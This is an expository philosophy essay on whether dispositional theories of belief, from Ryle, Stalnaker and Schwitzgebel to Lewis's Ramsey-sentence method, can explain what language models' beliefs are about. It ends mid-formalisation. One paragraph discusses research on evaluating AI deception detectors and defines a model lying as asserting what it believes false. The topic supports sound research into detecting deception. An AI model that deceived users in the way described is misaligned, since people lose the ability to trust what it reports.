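# Dispositional theories of belief and the content of language models' beliefs

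## What the question asks

A dispositional theory of belief holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle gave the idea its best-known early form in 1949, and philosophers have since applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The theory seems to suit these models because it defines belief by what a thing would do, not by what it is made of. On this theory, the outputs a model would produce determine what it believes.

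Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of France and the model answers "Paris". On a dispositional theory, the answer may express a belief, provided that the model would also give it if the question were worded differently, would correct a user who wrote "Lyon", and would draw the obvious consequences. The belief is most naturally taken to be that Paris is the capital of France, but the model would also answer "Paris" if it believed that reference books name Paris as the capital, or that the questioner hopes to read "Paris". The theory has to explain which facts about what the model would output make its state a belief about the capital of France, rather than one of these other beliefs or no belief at all.

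The example is an easy one. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel found the models of early 2025 too inconsistent on many subjects to count as having anything like beliefs about them, but he granted that they show "excellent stability" on Paris. Any remaining difficulty in this case does not come from inconsistent answers.

### Belief, content, disposition

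According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude towards a proposition. A proposition is roughly what a declarative sentence is used to state, and the proposition someone believes is the content of the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a person who believes that the earth moves. The belief is about the earth, and its content is that the earth moves. Two people can share that content even if one would express it in English and the other in French.

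A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, distinguishes the condition from the event that brings it about (the trigger) and from the response (the manifestation). Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve when someone puts it in water. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble too, since a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it.

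Functionalism is closely related to the dispositional view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in a system, not because of its internal constitution. A dispositional account specifies a state by what it tends to cause, while a functional account also includes what tends to cause the state. Neither account rules out beliefs in a system made of silicon.

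### Three questions about one answer

People who disagree about whether a model "really believes" that Paris is the capital may be disagreeing about any of three things.

They may disagree about whether the model has beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the quickest argument that it does, which is that models can say what the capital of France is, so they know it, and knowledge is a special kind of belief. The paper does not treat this as conclusive, because a state can carry information without being a belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It treats the everyday practice of crediting models with beliefs as a defeasible reason to think that they have them, so long as "belief" means something metaphysically undemanding. It recommends more caution about crediting them with consciousness.

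Or the dispute may be about the type of attitude. A person can believe, hope or suppose that Paris is the capital, and the content is the same each time. *Are language models rational?* focuses on attitude type. It grants that models' internal states represent the world and asks whether any of those states are beliefs, which have their own standards of correctness.

The dispute about content assumes that the model has beliefs and that the state behind "Paris" is a belief rather than a hope. It concerns what makes that state a belief that Paris is the capital of France. Paterson, in *Doxastic Dispositions*, asks how far dispositions help individuate "belief-content pairs", and reports two common reasons for thinking that dispositions alone cannot individuate them. One is the functionalist view that a belief is whatever occupies a certain causal role. The other is a family of "Twin Earth" cases,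 in which two people are alike on the inside but think about different things because their surroundings differ.

To individuate a state is to say what makes it that state rather than another. We can individuate beliefs by their content. For example, the belief that Paris is the capital differs from the belief that Lyon is, because the two have different contents. But this does not explain how a state comes to have a content. Grounding content is the harder task of explaining, in terms that do not mention content, what makes a state have the content it does.

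AI researchers also use "grounding" in another sense, which goes back to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the problem with a learner who has only a dictionary, and so goes from symbols to more symbols without ever reaching the things they stand for. A model trained only on text appears to be in the same position, and Goldstein and Levinstein list this among the sceptical challenges to the idea that models have minds. Linking the model to perception or bodily action, the obvious remedy, would not ground content in the sense that matters here, for a reason that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes from Jerry Fodor. When a dog causes activity in someone's brain, the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina are also causes of that activity, and the causal chain alone does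 not settle which of these causes the activity represents. A language model with a camera would have the same problem.

### What a language model is disposed to do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers attached to the connections in an artificial neural network. As Millière and Buckner describe it, training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Further training teaches it the form of a conversation and favours replies that people rank highly. The finished model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software around the model picks one, usually by sampling (drawing at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the sequence and runs the model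 again on the longer sequence.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. If s is the input and t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of a possible reply, the last of them a marker that ends it, then

P(t₁ … tₖ | s) = P(t₁ | s) × P(t₂ | s t₁) × … × P(tₖ | s t₁ … tₖ₋₁).

A model's weights and sampling rule determine a probability distribution over replies to each input. The model's output dispositions thus amount to a function *f* from strings to probabilities over strings. A string here is a sequence of tokens identified by shape alone, not by meaning. The trigger is an input and the manifestation is an output. A disposition to answer "Paris" consists in *f* giving high probability to "Paris", "It's Paris" and similar replies across a range of inputs. *f* also covers inputs that nobody has typed, just as salt that never gets wet is still soluble.

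Inferring that models cannot believe anything because they only predict tokens is a mistake. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete account of what the system does. The probabilities in *f* are also not degrees of belief. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's objection that there is an intractable "bridging problem" between the probability of a token and confidence in a proposition. A model might give "Paris" a low probability as the first token of its reply just because the reply is likely to begin with "The".

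Many current systems do more than chat, but their actions also pass through *f*. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes agents that are built around a language model and live in a simulated town called Smallville. The agents' observations reach the model as sentences, and the model outputs their plans as sentences, which other software carries out.

### The circularity argument

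The dispositional theory and the function *f* together give rise to an argument that the theory cannot explain what a model's beliefs are about.

1. To believe that p is to have a certain set of dispositions, D(p).
2. For a language model, these are dispositions to produce text.
3. What collects just these dispositions under p is the content of something: of the model's other mental states, of the text, or of the conditions that count as normal.
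4. An account that uses content to pick out the dispositions does not ground content.

If all four hold, a dispositional theory does not ground the content of a model's beliefs. Models might still have beliefs with definite contents, and something other than their dispositions might explain those contents.

Premise 1 outlines the theory. Premise 2 takes a generous view of what belief requires. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief required dispositions to bodily action in a shared world, a text-only model could never believe anything, and no question about the content of its beliefs would arise. The drawback of the generous view is that a dispositionalist has no bodily behavior to cite when the believer is a text-only model. With humans, a dispositionalist can cite the way a person who wants a beer walks to the fridge, and can hope to describe the walking without mentioning what anything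 means.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The function *f* covers everything the model would output on every subject, and nothing in it marks which outputs belong to the belief about Paris. Sorting the outputs by the words they contain gives the wrong groups. "Paris" is also the right answer to the question of who carried off Helen of Troy, which has nothing to do with France. Advice that a traveller from London to the French capital should get off at the Gare du Nord does belong with the belief, although it need not contain the word "Paris". The railway advice and the one-word answer about France belong together because of what they mean.

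Content can enter at three points, and published accounts supply examples.

Theories of belief can use the content of text to specify what a system believes. Schwitzgebel uses "belief*" for belief without any requirement of consciousness. One of his conditions for a model to have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France is that it would consistently output this, or "text strings of similar content", when asked. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief that P with a declarative sentence that has P as its content and is stored in the agent's memory file.

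Content can enter a dispositional theory through other mental states. A speaker who believes that Paris is the capital will answer "Paris" if she wants to inform and "Lyon" if she wants to mislead, so her belief leads to a particular answer only in combination with a desire, which also has content. Some philosophers reply that a theory can define all such states together, using what they call a Ramsey sentence.

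A dispositional account can also rely on meaning when it specifies which conditions count as normal. In Schwitzgebel's 2002 example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He is disposed to agree when someone says so, but only if he understands the language and has not decided to lie. For a model, the conditions would have to exclude, among much else, a request to write a story in which France has moved its capital, and it is hard to say what such requests have in common without saying what they mean.

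The three need to be examined separately, because fixing one may not fix the others. A theory that defined beliefs and desires together, without assuming the content of any of them, might still describe the outputs by their meaning. If it then described the outputs as bare strings, it might still rely on meaning to say which contexts are normal. By premise 4, assuming content at any one point is enough to make the grounding fail, so a dispositionalist who rejects premise 3 can't assume content at any of the three.

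### Why a circular account can still be true

Dispositional accounts could still be true. But an account of belief that relies on content may be like a table of exchange rates, which can be correct but defines each currency's value in terms of the others and does not explain why any of them is worth something.

In 2002, Schwitzgebel wanted to say when it is right to describe a person as believing something, and he saw no harm in mentioning the person's other beliefs to do so. He thought this would be circular only if the aim were to reduce all talk of belief to talk of something else. His paper on superficialism makes a stronger claim, that facts about surface dispositions constitute or ground the fact that someone believes a given proposition. But even then, if the description of those dispositions can mention what a model's sentences mean, the theory may explain what it takes to believe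 a proposition while taking for granted that the sentences express one.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows how well an account of belief can predict a model's outputs without explaining what gives the belief its content. Smolin and Wilder presented language models with 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease, and asked for sixteen outputs on every case, such as probability estimates, decisions and bets. Their statistical model assumes that all sixteen depend on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the outputs in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that talk of belief helps to predict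 what these models do, though Smolin and Wilder explicitly set aside whether belief consists in being predictable in this way. But the experimenters chose the proposition themselves and wrote sixteen prompts that bear on it. Their method can estimate how strongly a model believes a proposition that someone else has specified, but it doesn't explain what makes the belief one about kidney disease.

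The difference has practical consequences, because some definitions of misconduct mention belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss one such definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, on which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. By that test, a model that names Lyon as the capital of France is lying if it believes the capital is Paris, but not if it believes only that "Paris" is the usual reply. They warn that for current models the facts about beliefs and goals may, in the worst case, be underdetermined, which would leave anyone building a lie detector without reliable examples to test it on.

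## What dispositional theories say belief is

According to the simplest dispositional theory, S believes that p if and only if S would assert that p when asked about it. Anyone can apply this test to a chatbot, and it gives sensible results on simple questions about France.

### One conditional or many

The conditional fails as a definition even for people. Schwitzgebel's Joe, who has beer in his fridge, may be too stingy to admit this to a thirsty guest, but he still believes it. A liar asserts what she does not believe. A disposition can also be masked, which means that it is present but something prevents it from showing. A believer who has lost her voice still believes what she cannot say. The problem is not specific to belief, since a fragile glass wrapped in padding is still fragile even if it would not break when dropped. Paterson concludes that no conditional, however refined, can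 define a disposition. On his account, to call the glass fragile is to say that a blow or a fall could cause it to break. For a language model, a hidden instruction from its operator never to discuss France would work like the padding.

Ryle's own account was richer than the simple conditional. In his example, a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to tell herself and others so, agree when they say it, object when they deny it and draw conclusions from it. She also tends to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn people. Because the belief consists in this whole range of tendencies, a skater who says nothing but keeps away from the middle of the pond can still have it.

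An observer could describe the path Ryle's skater takes across the pond without mentioning what anything means. But Ryle identifies her speech by its content, for example when he has her agree with assertions "to that effect". A text-only model can't skate or shudder, so when we apply Ryle's account to it, we are left mostly with the behavior he describes by its content.

Paterson states a strict version of the theory, which he calls Simple Behaviourism and later replaces with a more complex one. On the strict version, each proposition has its own behavioural disposition, shared by everyone who believes the proposition and no one else. Two beliefs have the same content if and only if they give their owners the same behavioural dispositions. Each disposition has to cover many reactions, which can differ in both trigger and manifestation. For example, someone who believes that the volcano is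 erupting may reply "get under the tables!" when a friend asks what to do, and may run for cover at the sight of smoke.

Simple Behaviourism guarantees that some disposition corresponds to each proposition, but it gives no method for finding the right one. In the volcano case, we find it by asking what a person who thought a volcano was erupting would do. If the theory is true, a model's dispositions could distinguish its belief about Paris from its other beliefs, but we would still have no explanation of why those dispositions correspond to that proposition.

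### Belief paired with desire

Robert Stalnaker, in his book *Inquiry* (1984), defines belief by the success of actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his definitions of desire and belief, which amount to this:

- S desires that P if S is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if S's beliefs were true.
- S believes that P if S is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy S's desires if P and S's other beliefs were true.

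The definition covers silence and lying without exceptions, because it never requires believers to say what they believe. Joe wants to keep his beer, and saying nothing to the guest serves that desire if there is beer in the fridge. The misleading answer "Lyon" likewise serves the speaker's desire if the capital is Paris.

Stalnaker's definition also describes outputs differently from Ryle's account. Suppose that a travel assistant built on a language model wants a user to reach the French capital, and outputs "Take the train to Paris". This output would tend to satisfy the desire if Paris were the capital, but not if Lyon were. On Stalnaker's definition, the output can therefore count in favour of the belief that Paris is the capital because of its likely effects, without our first having to establish what it means. But it would have those effects only if the user understood English.

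The definition of belief may be circular because it refers to desires and "other beliefs". Whether an action would satisfy a desire depends on what the desire is for, and the definition of desire refers in turn to beliefs. The mention of P does not add to the problem, since any definition of believing that P has to mention P.

Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a related definition in 1990, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quote: x believes something if and only if x is disposed, under certain circumstances, to act as if a particular state of affairs obtained. The circumstances include x's desires and needs as well as conditions outside x, and the state of affairs need not be actual. The definition suits animals, which can act as if there were food behind a door without having a word for food. It is less helpful with a text-only model. For such a model, acting as if Paris were the capital of France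 consists largely of producing sentences that would be true or useful if it were, and we can recognise those sentences only if we know what they mean.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini classify both definitions as narrow dispositionalism. On this view, belief consists in dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, and it does not require conscious experience.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

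Schwitzgebel adds conscious experience and drops the search for a strict definition. His account uses stereotypes, which are clusters of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. For a hot-tempered person, it includes reacting angrily to minor provocations and being slow to cool off after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just matching this stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is likewise just matching the dispositional stereotype for that belief.

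The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge contains dispositions of three kinds:

- Behavioural dispositions lead to speech and action, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge or going there when one wants a beer.
- Cognitive dispositions lead to other mental states, such as the conclusion that there is beer in the house.
- Phenomenal dispositions lead to conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise on finding the fridge empty.

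Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the approach to desires, intentions, fears and other attitudes. His post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows the stereotype to come from either everyday psychology or science.

No single disposition in the stereotype is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief. How close the match must be depends on the context and the judgement of whoever is describing her. Schwitzgebel regards this looseness as an advantage because it lets him describe people who neither clearly have a belief nor clearly lack it.

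One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Another is Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, yet grows suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Geraldine feels sure of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so she doesn't simply have a middling degree of confidence, and neither does Ellen. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

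He compares this with personality. We can begin a list of the ways a smart person is disposed to think and act, but "it seems impossible to finish it without circularity", and he says the same holds for belief. He concludes that a stereotype must be the cluster of dispositions people are apt to associate with a belief when the need arises, and cannot be a list they have consciously drawn up. Probably nobody has considered what it would be like to believe that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but anyone can work out some of what such a believer would do.

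The custard example supports his view that we can use a stereotype without listing every disposition in it. It also shows that we work out those dispositions from the content of the belief. We can predict what the believer would do because we already know what it would be for a bowling ball to be full of custard. Someone who wants to ground content in dispositions has to start from the dispositions and work out the content instead.

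His treatment of a Twin Earth case relies on content more openly. Wayne lives on Earth, and Dwayne lives on a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves exactly like water. The two men are molecule-for-molecule alike, setting aside the difference between the liquids, but Schwitzgebel replies that they do not share all their dispositions. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on surroundings can say that Wayne is disposed to utter a sentence about water, while Dwayne is disposed to utter a sentence about the other liquid. This lets a dispositionalist tell the two beliefs apart, but only by describing what the men would say in terms of its meaning, since they would make the same sounds.

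### Belief* in a language model

Since phenomenal dispositions belong to the stereotype, a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between case of a believer. Belief* leaves consciousness out. Schwitzgebel offers five conditions that together would suffice for a model to have the belief* that P, and he says they could be refined or extended.

| What the model does | Where the condition mentions content |
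|---|---|
| When directly asked about P, it consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content that are consistent with P. | "Similar content", consistency with P, and a question about P |
| It frequently does the same when P is relevant to other text it is producing, for instance when P supports an inference to Q and someone has asked about Q. | Relevance, and support for an inference |
| It rarely outputs negations of P, or text that would naturally count as a claim of ignorance about P if a human wrote it. It also rarely negates what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*. | Negation, what a human would mean, what follows from P, and other beliefs* |
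| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier. | Implication, truth, and other beliefs* |
| It keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P. | Evidence against the truth of P |

All five conditions mention content. In the first, Schwitzgebel counts strings with content similar to P as well as P itself, because a model that always answered "It's Paris" would fail a requirement to output exactly "Paris is the capital of France". Negation is also hard to recognise from wording alone, since "Lyon is the capital of France" conflicts with the belief about Paris without containing the word "not". The fourth condition allows for an internal state, but identifies it as one that makes Q easier to output.

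Schwitzgebel illustrated his verdict on early 2025 models with his own trials. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first named iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed 27 as the number of cobalt, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that the models probably lacked beliefs* on these subjects but had one about Paris. He also wrote that the situation was changing fast, so the verdict should not be applied to later models.

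To notice in his tests that Claude had contradicted itself, Schwitzgebel had to take its words as claims about iron and cobalt. That is reasonable if he wants to know whether the model is reliable enough for us to speak of beliefs*. But the inconsistency he found is between the contents of Claude's answers, so it cannot give those answers their content.

### Language agents and the place of consciousness

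Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a more confident conclusion about language agents, their name for systems like the inhabitants of Smallville. On their reading of narrow dispositionalism, the test for belief is whether the agent's behavioural dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agents in Smallville have the dispositions that narrow dispositionalism requires. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. This looks like a disposition to bring about a successful party, given what the agent had observed. For such an agent, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the memory file that begins "You desire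 that". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable version of narrow dispositionalism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. They add that on the theories of Stalnaker and Marcus, even a simple program trained by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

The party is good evidence that the stored sentences guide the agent over many steps, which a single answer about Paris could not show. It is weaker evidence about where content comes from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini know that the goal is a party because it is written in English in the agent's description. The agent's behaviour shows that this sentence has the effects expected of a desire for a party, but they take its meaning for granted.

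Liberal dispositionalism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call "wide", would make the agents borderline believers at most, if the agents are not conscious. They doubt that belief and desire need consciousness. It seems conceivable to them that someone's desire to do her duty could move her to act without giving her any pleasure. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that phenomenal dispositions provide a better explanation than cognitive ones alone. Either kind of disposition answers the usual objections to defining the mind by behaviour.

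In his paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel defends the requirement mostly by appeal to what we care about. When we ask what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees, we want to know how she would feel about them as well as what she would say. He imagines someone who behaves as though dungarees were hideous but feels delight, or experiences nothing except the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person believes the dungarees are hideous. The case is persuasive about mismatched experience, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a system with no experience at all lacks beliefs. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to diverge there, and he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of the theory.

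Whether a language model is conscious might affect whether it qualifies for belief, but it matters less to the question of what its beliefs are about. The phenomenal dispositions in Schwitzgebel's stereotype for believing there is beer in the fridge include surprise at finding no beer and silently saying "there's beer in my fridge". He identifies both by what they are about, just as he does the spoken sentence. A dispositionalist would therefore still have to say what made a conscious model's surprise a surprise about Paris.

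### The case for stored representations

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficial because it holds that only actual and potential behaviour and experience, together with cognitive states definable in terms of them, determine what someone believes. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a "deep" view, on which a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, something like a sentence that the mind stores and uses. They hold that this relation counts as belief rather than some other attitude because it follows the laws that cognitive science finds about how beliefs form, persist and change. They think a theory of belief should be about these representations because the representations explain people's dispositions.

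Part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case concerns causation. A glass does not break from fragility alone, because something has to hit it. If a belief is a disposition, something else must cause the believer's actions, presumably whatever underlies the disposition. They see two candidates. One is a state of the brain, but nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief. The other is a mental representation, in which case the dispositionalist has in effect accepted their theory.

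In 2002, Schwitzgebel allowed that an underlying state may cause the behaviour, and even that one could identify the belief with this state if the state always came with the right dispositions. His 2025 paper adds that "because" does not always introduce a cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and the slope of a curve can increase because the equation is exponential.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported in 1956. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. The difference arises because a representation that contains "not" takes more work to apply. A dispositionalist can say that one belief disposes people to sort quickly and the other slowly, but this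 only restates the result. The experiment therefore gives good reason to look for structure behind beliefs. It does not show that having a belief consists in having that structure, because a dispositionalist can accept the explanation of the delay and still define belief by the behaviour.

Schwitzgebel replies to the scientific case that studying human cognitive architecture produces a science of humans, or perhaps of mammals, and that a general account of belief should leave room for aliens and machines that work differently. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan behaves, feels and reasons the same way but has a different internal structure. If we reserved "belief" for Trina's state, we would want a new word for what the two share, and Schwitzgebel thinks we would soon find the new word more useful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may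 not count as having beliefs on a theory that defines belief by human psychology.

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) raises three problems for representationalism. Representationalists must explain which representation causes a given action, which representations a person has stored, and how something that is either stored or not can account for gradual changes of belief. His post *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) develops the second problem. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, so she seemingly also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, but she can't have stored a separate representation for each of these beliefs.

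Representationalists usually reply that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. Schwitzgebel objects that this makes belief too easy to have. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up digits can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't believe it until they do the sum. He also doesn't see how anyone could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs about beer are the core ones.

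Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum responded to an earlier version of this problem, about the number of planets. They consider it an empirical matter, because judging a stored proposition should take less time than inferring a new one, other things being equal. They concede that other things are often not equal. For example, recalling an old password may take longer than working out something one has never considered. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* questions whether anyone could separate these differences in timing from the time it takes to process the words. The objection counts against the idea that every belief has its own stored sentence, but has less force against the weaker claim that some representations help explain what people believe.

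Two of the points in *Against dispositionalism* bear directly on content. The first is that Schwitzgebel never explains why a given belief has the stereotype it does. The second is that beliefs are true or false, and it is unclear in what sense a disposition could be, since the fragility of a glass, for example, is neither. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that representations can represent the world correctly or incorrectly. This is right, but it assumes that the representations already have contents. If a model stored a representation that it used whenever it answered questions about the French capital, we would know where to look for its belief, but we would still have to explain what made the representation mean that Paris is the capital of France.

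### Which question each theory answers

In 2002, Schwitzgebel aimed to say when ordinary ascriptions of belief are correct, which is a more modest aim than explaining content in other terms. He thought that asking what belief really is made no more sense than asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. He can therefore describe outputs by their content without undermining that aim. His later work is somewhat more ambitious, since he hopes that a Ramsey sentence could in principle eliminate the terms for cognitive dispositions.

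Ryle is harder to place. Philosophers usually read him as trying to replace talk about the mind with talk about behaviour, but Schwitzgebel points to his remarks on silent conversations and tunes in the head. Stuart Hampshire, reviewing Ryle's ideas in 1950, saw an "ambiguity of purpose" on this point. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether existing systems have beliefs and desires in order to find out whether those systems can fare well or badly. They can therefore rely on the meanings of the sentences in the memory file. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to explain the regularities that psychologists find in belief, and they do so using representations whose contents they do not try to explain.

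Schwitzgebel quotes a strict version of the more ambitious aim from Sydney Shoemaker, a functionalist writing in 1981. A state is functionally definable in the strong sense if one can define it without using any mental terms. Even this standard may be too weak for explaining content. For example, "The model outputs a sentence that means that Paris is the capital" contains no obviously mental term, but it presupposes that the sentence has content.

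Of the definitions above, Stalnaker's comes closest to the ambitious aim. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read him, he identifies other mental states, as well as belief, by the roles they play in explaining behaviour. That makes circularity a more serious problem for his account than for Schwitzgebel's. Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* (2020) that Ramsey sentences can remove the circularity from behaviourism as well as from functionalism, if the theory may refer to whatever underlies the dispositions. Stalnaker's definitions can explain content only if a method like this specifies beliefs and desires together without assuming what either is about.

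## Defining belief through desires and other beliefs

No belief leads to any particular behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to behaviourism to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both published it in 1957. It gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but goes out without a coat or an umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. Whether Gene takes an umbrella depends on what he wants and on what else he believes, such as whether umbrellas keep rain off. If we define his belief by his behaviour, we have to mention these other states, and defining his desires by his behaviour requires mentioning his beliefs.

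### Why the qualifications do not run out

In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm tested Franz Brentano's thesis that we cannot describe mental attitudes in the language we use for merely physical things. For example, James cannot shoot a tiger in India unless there is a tiger there, but he can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any. To refute Brentano, one would have to define belief without using any word that works like "believes". Chisholm rejected attempts to do this through linguistic behaviour and responses to signs, then turned to expectation, which he thought was the attitude most likely to be definable in this way.

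Chisholm tried defining expectation by saying that a person expects an event if she is in a bodily state that the event would fulfil, or that its absence would disrupt. "Fulfil" might mean what psychologists call reinforcement, and "disrupt" might mean surprise or shock. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Meeting her should fulfil his state, but it will not if he takes her for someone else. We could add that he must recognise her, but "recognise" is a word for a mental state. Even with this addition, the definition fails if Jones thinks the railway station is the bus terminal, because he will be surprised to find his aunt there. It can also fail if he isn't looking for her or is busy satisfying a stronger desire. Every repair mentions something that Jones perceives, believes or wants. Chisholm allowed that the simple expectancies of infants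 and animals might still fit a definition of this kind.

In a footnote, Chisholm criticised a 1946 proposal by R. B. Braithwaite that resembles Stalnaker's definition of belief. Roughly, someone believes a proposition if he would act in a way that tends to satisfy his "springs of action" if the proposition is true. Chisholm's counterexample is a man who wants to survive a trip over Niagara Falls, believes correctly that the water at the bottom is deep, and goes over. His action does not tend to satisfy his desire, even though the proposition is true. Stalnaker's definition can handle this case because it concerns what would happen if all the man's other beliefs were true as well, and he presumably believes that deep water makes the fall safe. But mentioning "other beliefs" makes the definition look circular.

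Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about pain. People with a strong enough motive can suppress every sign of excruciating pain, and skilled actors can acquire a reliable disposition to wince and groan without being in pain. He added that it is hard to describe the right disposition except as a disposition to behave as if one were in pain, which uses the word being defined.

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He compared an organism to a machine whose table gives, for each state and input, the probabilities of the outputs and next states. The table specifies the states only through these probabilities. If believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry were states of such a machine, the table would define both. The belief could then be a disposition to take an umbrella after seeing the forecast while also wanting to stay dry.

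The drawback is that each state in the table is a total state of the machine. Two models that both believe that Paris is the capital would be in different total states if one aimed to inform and the other aimed to mislead, and the table would have no entry for the belief they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists now prefer a method that David Lewis published in 1972.

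### Lewis's method

Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) explains the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these three names before, so they learn what the names mean only from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The detective identifies X partly by his dealings with Z, and Z partly by his dealings with X, but this isn't circular because the story as a whole identifies all three together.

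Lewis suggests treating the words for mental states as if they were names the detective introduced. The detective's story then corresponds to everyday psychology, the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states arise and what they lead to. According to a typical platitude, someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus tends to go into certain further states and respond in a certain way. Lewis calls the words that the theory introduces T-terms, and all its other words, which people already understood, O-terms. In psychology, the O-terms must be enough to describe stimuli, responses and what causes what.

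Lewis did not think that anyone had really invented the vocabulary of belief and desire in this way. He called the story a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would mean if it were true. He requires only that most of the platitudes hold, so a few may be false. But if nothing came close to fitting them, none of the mental terms would refer to anything. On Lewis's account, a language model whose states came nowhere near fitting the platitudes would have no beliefs, rather than beliefs with peculiar contents.

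### One belief, one aim and one output

A theory of a very simple language model might consist of three statements.

1. Training on texts that contain "Paris is the capital of France" tends to cause the belief that Paris is the capital of France.
2. The instruction "Answer accurately" tends to cause the aim of informing the user.
3. When the belief and the aim are both present, the input "What is the capital of France?" tends to cause the output "Paris".

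The theory has two T-terms, "the belief that Paris is the capital of France" and "the aim of informing the user". Abbreviate them as b and a, and write the conjunction of the three statements as

T[b, a].

The next step is to replace the two names, wherever they occur, with the variables x₁ and x₂:

T[x₁, x₂].

Written out, this reads: training on texts that contain "Paris is the capital of France" tends to cause x₁, the instruction "Answer accurately" tends to cause x₂, and when x₁ and x₂ are both present, the question tends to cause the output "Paris". It is not yet a statement, because it leaves open what x₁ and x₂ are. Binding the variables turns it into one:

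∃x₁ ∃x₂ T[x₁, x₂].

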